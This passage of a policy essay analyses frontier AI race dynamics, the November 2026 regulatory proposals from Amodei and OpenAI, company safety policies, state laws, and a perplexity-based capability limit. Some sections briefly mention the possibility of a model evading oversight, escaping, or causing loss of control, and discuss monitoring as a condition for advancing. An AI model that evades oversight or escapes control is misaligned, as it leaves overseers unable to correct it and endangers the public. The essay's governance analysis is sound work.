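Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still thinks American companies can slow down, because they are ahead of Chinese ones and export controls can preserve that lead. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off remote access to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

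A single American company cannot safely use its whole lead over China for precautions if another American company is closer behind. Suppose full precautions for Heron would take nine months, its developer is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, and that rival is nine months ahead of the best Chinese company. In the race model, if hostility is 1, the developer can use only three months, enough for a third of the precautions. If the American companies agreed to take the same precautions, their nearest rival would be the Chinese company, and they could all use the full nine months. The argument from China's position therefore supports common rules for American companies much better than a delay by one of them.

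Developers can also use their lead only once. After nine months of waiting, the Chinese company would have caught up with the second American one, unless it had slowed down too or chip shortages had held it back. Distillation and stolen weights could close the gap sooner. But a company doesn't have to stop completely to take precautions. thezvi also thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if Chinese developers would have to advance the frontier themselves instead of following others.

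A newer model casts doubt on relying mainly on export controls. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a leader and a laggard. In some conditions both prefer to pause, and in others both race. In the case the newspaper thinks Amodei has in mind, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. In the model, that situation ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. Telling Chinese officials more about incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in might therefore slow China more effectively than tighter export controls, though a two-player model can't prove this.

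China's response so far has been hostile. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global governance. Amodei wants both cooperation on safety and restrictions on chips, and each makes the other harder to achieve.

### What company policies say about rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while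 competitors continued. Fortune (2026) reports that the new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts.

The change follows the logic of the race model, in which a leader with a small lead can take few precautions without being overtaken. But if every company promises only to match the others, no company has to go first. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and has a commercial reason to conclude that the lead isn't. The policy still allows more caution than it requires. Anthropic delayed its next model in November even though, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

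OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its High level of danger, and also during development for those that reach Critical. But OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, so this exception may be changed or dropped.

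The exception makes some sense for misuse, because OpenAI's refusals protect fewer people if criminals can get the same help from a rival's model that lacks safeguards. It makes much less sense for misalignment, because a rival's dangerous model doesn't make an escape by OpenAI's own model less harmful.

### Which laws reach inside the company?

A law could solve this problem by binding every company, but most frontier AI law starts to apply when a model is publicly released. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers that put general-purpose models on the European market. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, including those from development, so their duties also cover the months before release. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But if a company used Heron only for its own research, most of these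 duties would not apply.

California's SB 53 covers more of what developers do internally. Besides the report due at each release, large developers must publish a safety framework that also covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

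Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei describes it and the other two state laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Officials might learn from these disclosures that Heron was dangerous, but they would need other powers to stop its developer from using it.

### Two proposals from November 2026

Amodei's proposal of 30 November would supply those powers. In June he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. He now wants it to be able to block training and internal use as well, which addresses Lifland's complaint that most safety rules don't cover what happens inside the company.

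The law would have five parts. Developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber and other national-security dangers, and for loss of control. Evaluators would work inside each company, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Finally, an agency could block a model whose capabilities had passed a set threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power, but proposes no values for the thresholds.

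Amodei would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that companies would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules. Liability gives a company a reason to take precautions the regulator didn't think of. It can't replace the rules, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

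OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, building on an essay by Pachocki from eight days earlier. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and no company would cross a limit until it had shown its safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safeguards improved. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

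| | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | A qualified government agency | Developers, by agreement |
| How would they measure capability? | Left to the agency | Perplexity and other tests |
| What must a developer show first? | Safety and security that match the model's capability | Reliable monitoring, for the first threshold |
| Who could stop a company? | The government | The company itself, under its commitment |

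The two proposals can be combined, because an agency could adopt a threshold that the companies had already agreed on. OpenAI also supports mandatory national regulation, as Lehane (2026) explained in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. In the race model, an agreement on a threshold would let every team take more precautions than it would choose alone.

### What does perplexity measure?

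A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how surprised it is, on average, by the token that really comes next. For a text of N tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct one,

log-perplexity = −(sum of log p) ÷ N.

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model with lower perplexity predicts the text better.

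Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has tested its models on a fixed sample of company code that it kept out of their training. The table shows the results from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities at about this level |
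|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Regularly solving old open problems in mathematics |

Small differences in score add up over a long text. A model that scores 0.76 gives a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model scoring 0.91 does.

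The measure has two advantages for a shared limit. Ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, but perplexity can keep improving for much longer. Developers can also calculate it during pretraining, before reinforcement learning or internal use begins. Timing matters to Pachocki because he expects AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Those advances might outpace improvements in monitoring.

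Comparing companies is harder, partly because their systems may split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "cybersecurity" a probability of 1/16. If one developer's system treats it as a single token, the perplexity is 16. If the other's system splits it into two, the perplexity is 4, although the predictions are equally good. Evaluators can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Differences in training data are a bigger problem. A model trained on a lot of code will score well on code without necessarily being more dangerous, and a company could lower its score on any test text it obtained in advance. An outside evaluator would need a secret text and would have to replace it regularly.

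Perplexity also doesn't capture much of what a company adds after pretraining. A developer could keep Heron's base model just inside the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make it far better at breaking into computers. OpenAI proposes other tests alongside perplexity, and those would probably have to be the main check on specific dangers.

Publishing the scores could also lead companies to take more risks, as teams in the race model often do when they know one another's capabilities. Pachocki admits that competitors can learn more about OpenAI's position from his figures. But the companies can't agree on a limit without a common measure, and Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Giving the scores to a trusted evaluator, who would announce only whether a company had crossed the limit, could provide most of the benefit with less of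 the danger.

### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the largest companies can afford many lawyers and would write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, alleges that Amodei's plan would put other companies under auditors with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

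The charge oversimplifies the effect on small companies, because Amodei and OpenAI would both limit the rules to developers at the frontier. A capability limit would also bind the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. Still, a company trying to reach the frontier would face costs that today's leaders didn't have at its size. The concern about auditors is reasonable whatever Hot Air's motives, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them know one another. Lehane's essay supports AB 1405, a California bill that would set independence requirements for AI auditors. A regulator could also assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies pick their own.

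### Would regulators know enough?

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An official who can block a training run could favour a friendly company or punish a critic. Amodei's June proposal limited the blocking power to four kinds of risk and called for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His new proposal adds a defined administrative process, but it also extends the power to training and internal use, which gives a bad official more to abuse.

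Officials may also get things wrong. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need, and says this is why Anthropic asked only for transparency in earlier years. OpenAI's plan for federal regulation has a related weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the plan lists obligations without stating the steps that must come first. For example, a government can't enforce a test for loss of control until somebody has developed a good one and trained people to run it.

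Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that companies adopt rough safety practices before the science is ready, say openly that they are provisional, and revise them often, much as they develop their products. Karnofsky thinks waiting for mature research could take decades. A law could work similarly by fixing who must be tested and letting an agency update the tests. This approach is harder to apply to a power to block training, because a mistaken block would hurt a company far more than a badly designed reporting requirement.

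### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

Competition law generally forbids competing companies from agreeing to produce less, because customers usually end up paying more. An agreement to delay the release of Heron and its rivals could look like a cartel, even if every company signed it for the sake of safety. Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

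Agreeing on how to test models is probably less risky under antitrust law than agreeing on when to sell them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set standards together while legislation is under way. Congress could exempt agreements to limit pace from antitrust law, or it could impose the limits itself. Imposing them is simpler, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with its competitors.

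### Could anyone enforce a limit?

thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they have teeth. He expects that a company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements and revealed very little. Anthropic already has one safety framework for complying with SB 53 and another that it uses as its own policy. Similarly, the leading companies test their models now, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. The power to block a model would provide a consequence, if officials were willing to use it against a company worth over a trillion dollars.

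Enforcement between countries is harder still. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them, according to The New Indian Express. A data centre training Heron's successor looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. An international limit would therefore need inspectors inside the data centres or reliable records from the chips. Evaluators inside American companies could develop those methods domestically first.

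### Those who want a ban and those who want no brake

Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that they have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. If nobody knows how to control such a system, no waiting period or audit makes it safe to build. A ban also gives developers no chance to argue that their latest safeguards are good enough.

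A ban in one country would leave its rivals free to continue, which is the danger the race model describes. A ban would be much stronger if it covered everyone who could build superintelligence. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that did, since fear of authoritarian states would no longer be a reason to refuse. Amodei would still have his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. His Anthropic colleagues Marina Favaro and Jack Clark were more open to the idea in June, when they called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause development, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

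A country may not need an international agreement before it acts. The AI Futures Project's own scenario puts international coordination first, but its *How to pace the US frontier* now suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. An American law would show other governments that the rules were workable, but it would also reduce the US lead before anyone knew whether those governments would follow.

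President Trump opposes any slowdown. He has called fear of AI a "hoax", warned that strict rules could let China catch up and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". If winning matters as much as he says, hostility in the race model is close to its maximum. Even then, the leader can use its whole lead for precautions and still win, because a rival that took none would only draw level. Opposing any slowdown therefore makes sense only if the lead is close to zero, the danger is negligible or precautions don't work.

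Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have backed calls for an AI bill. Trump could veto such a bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.
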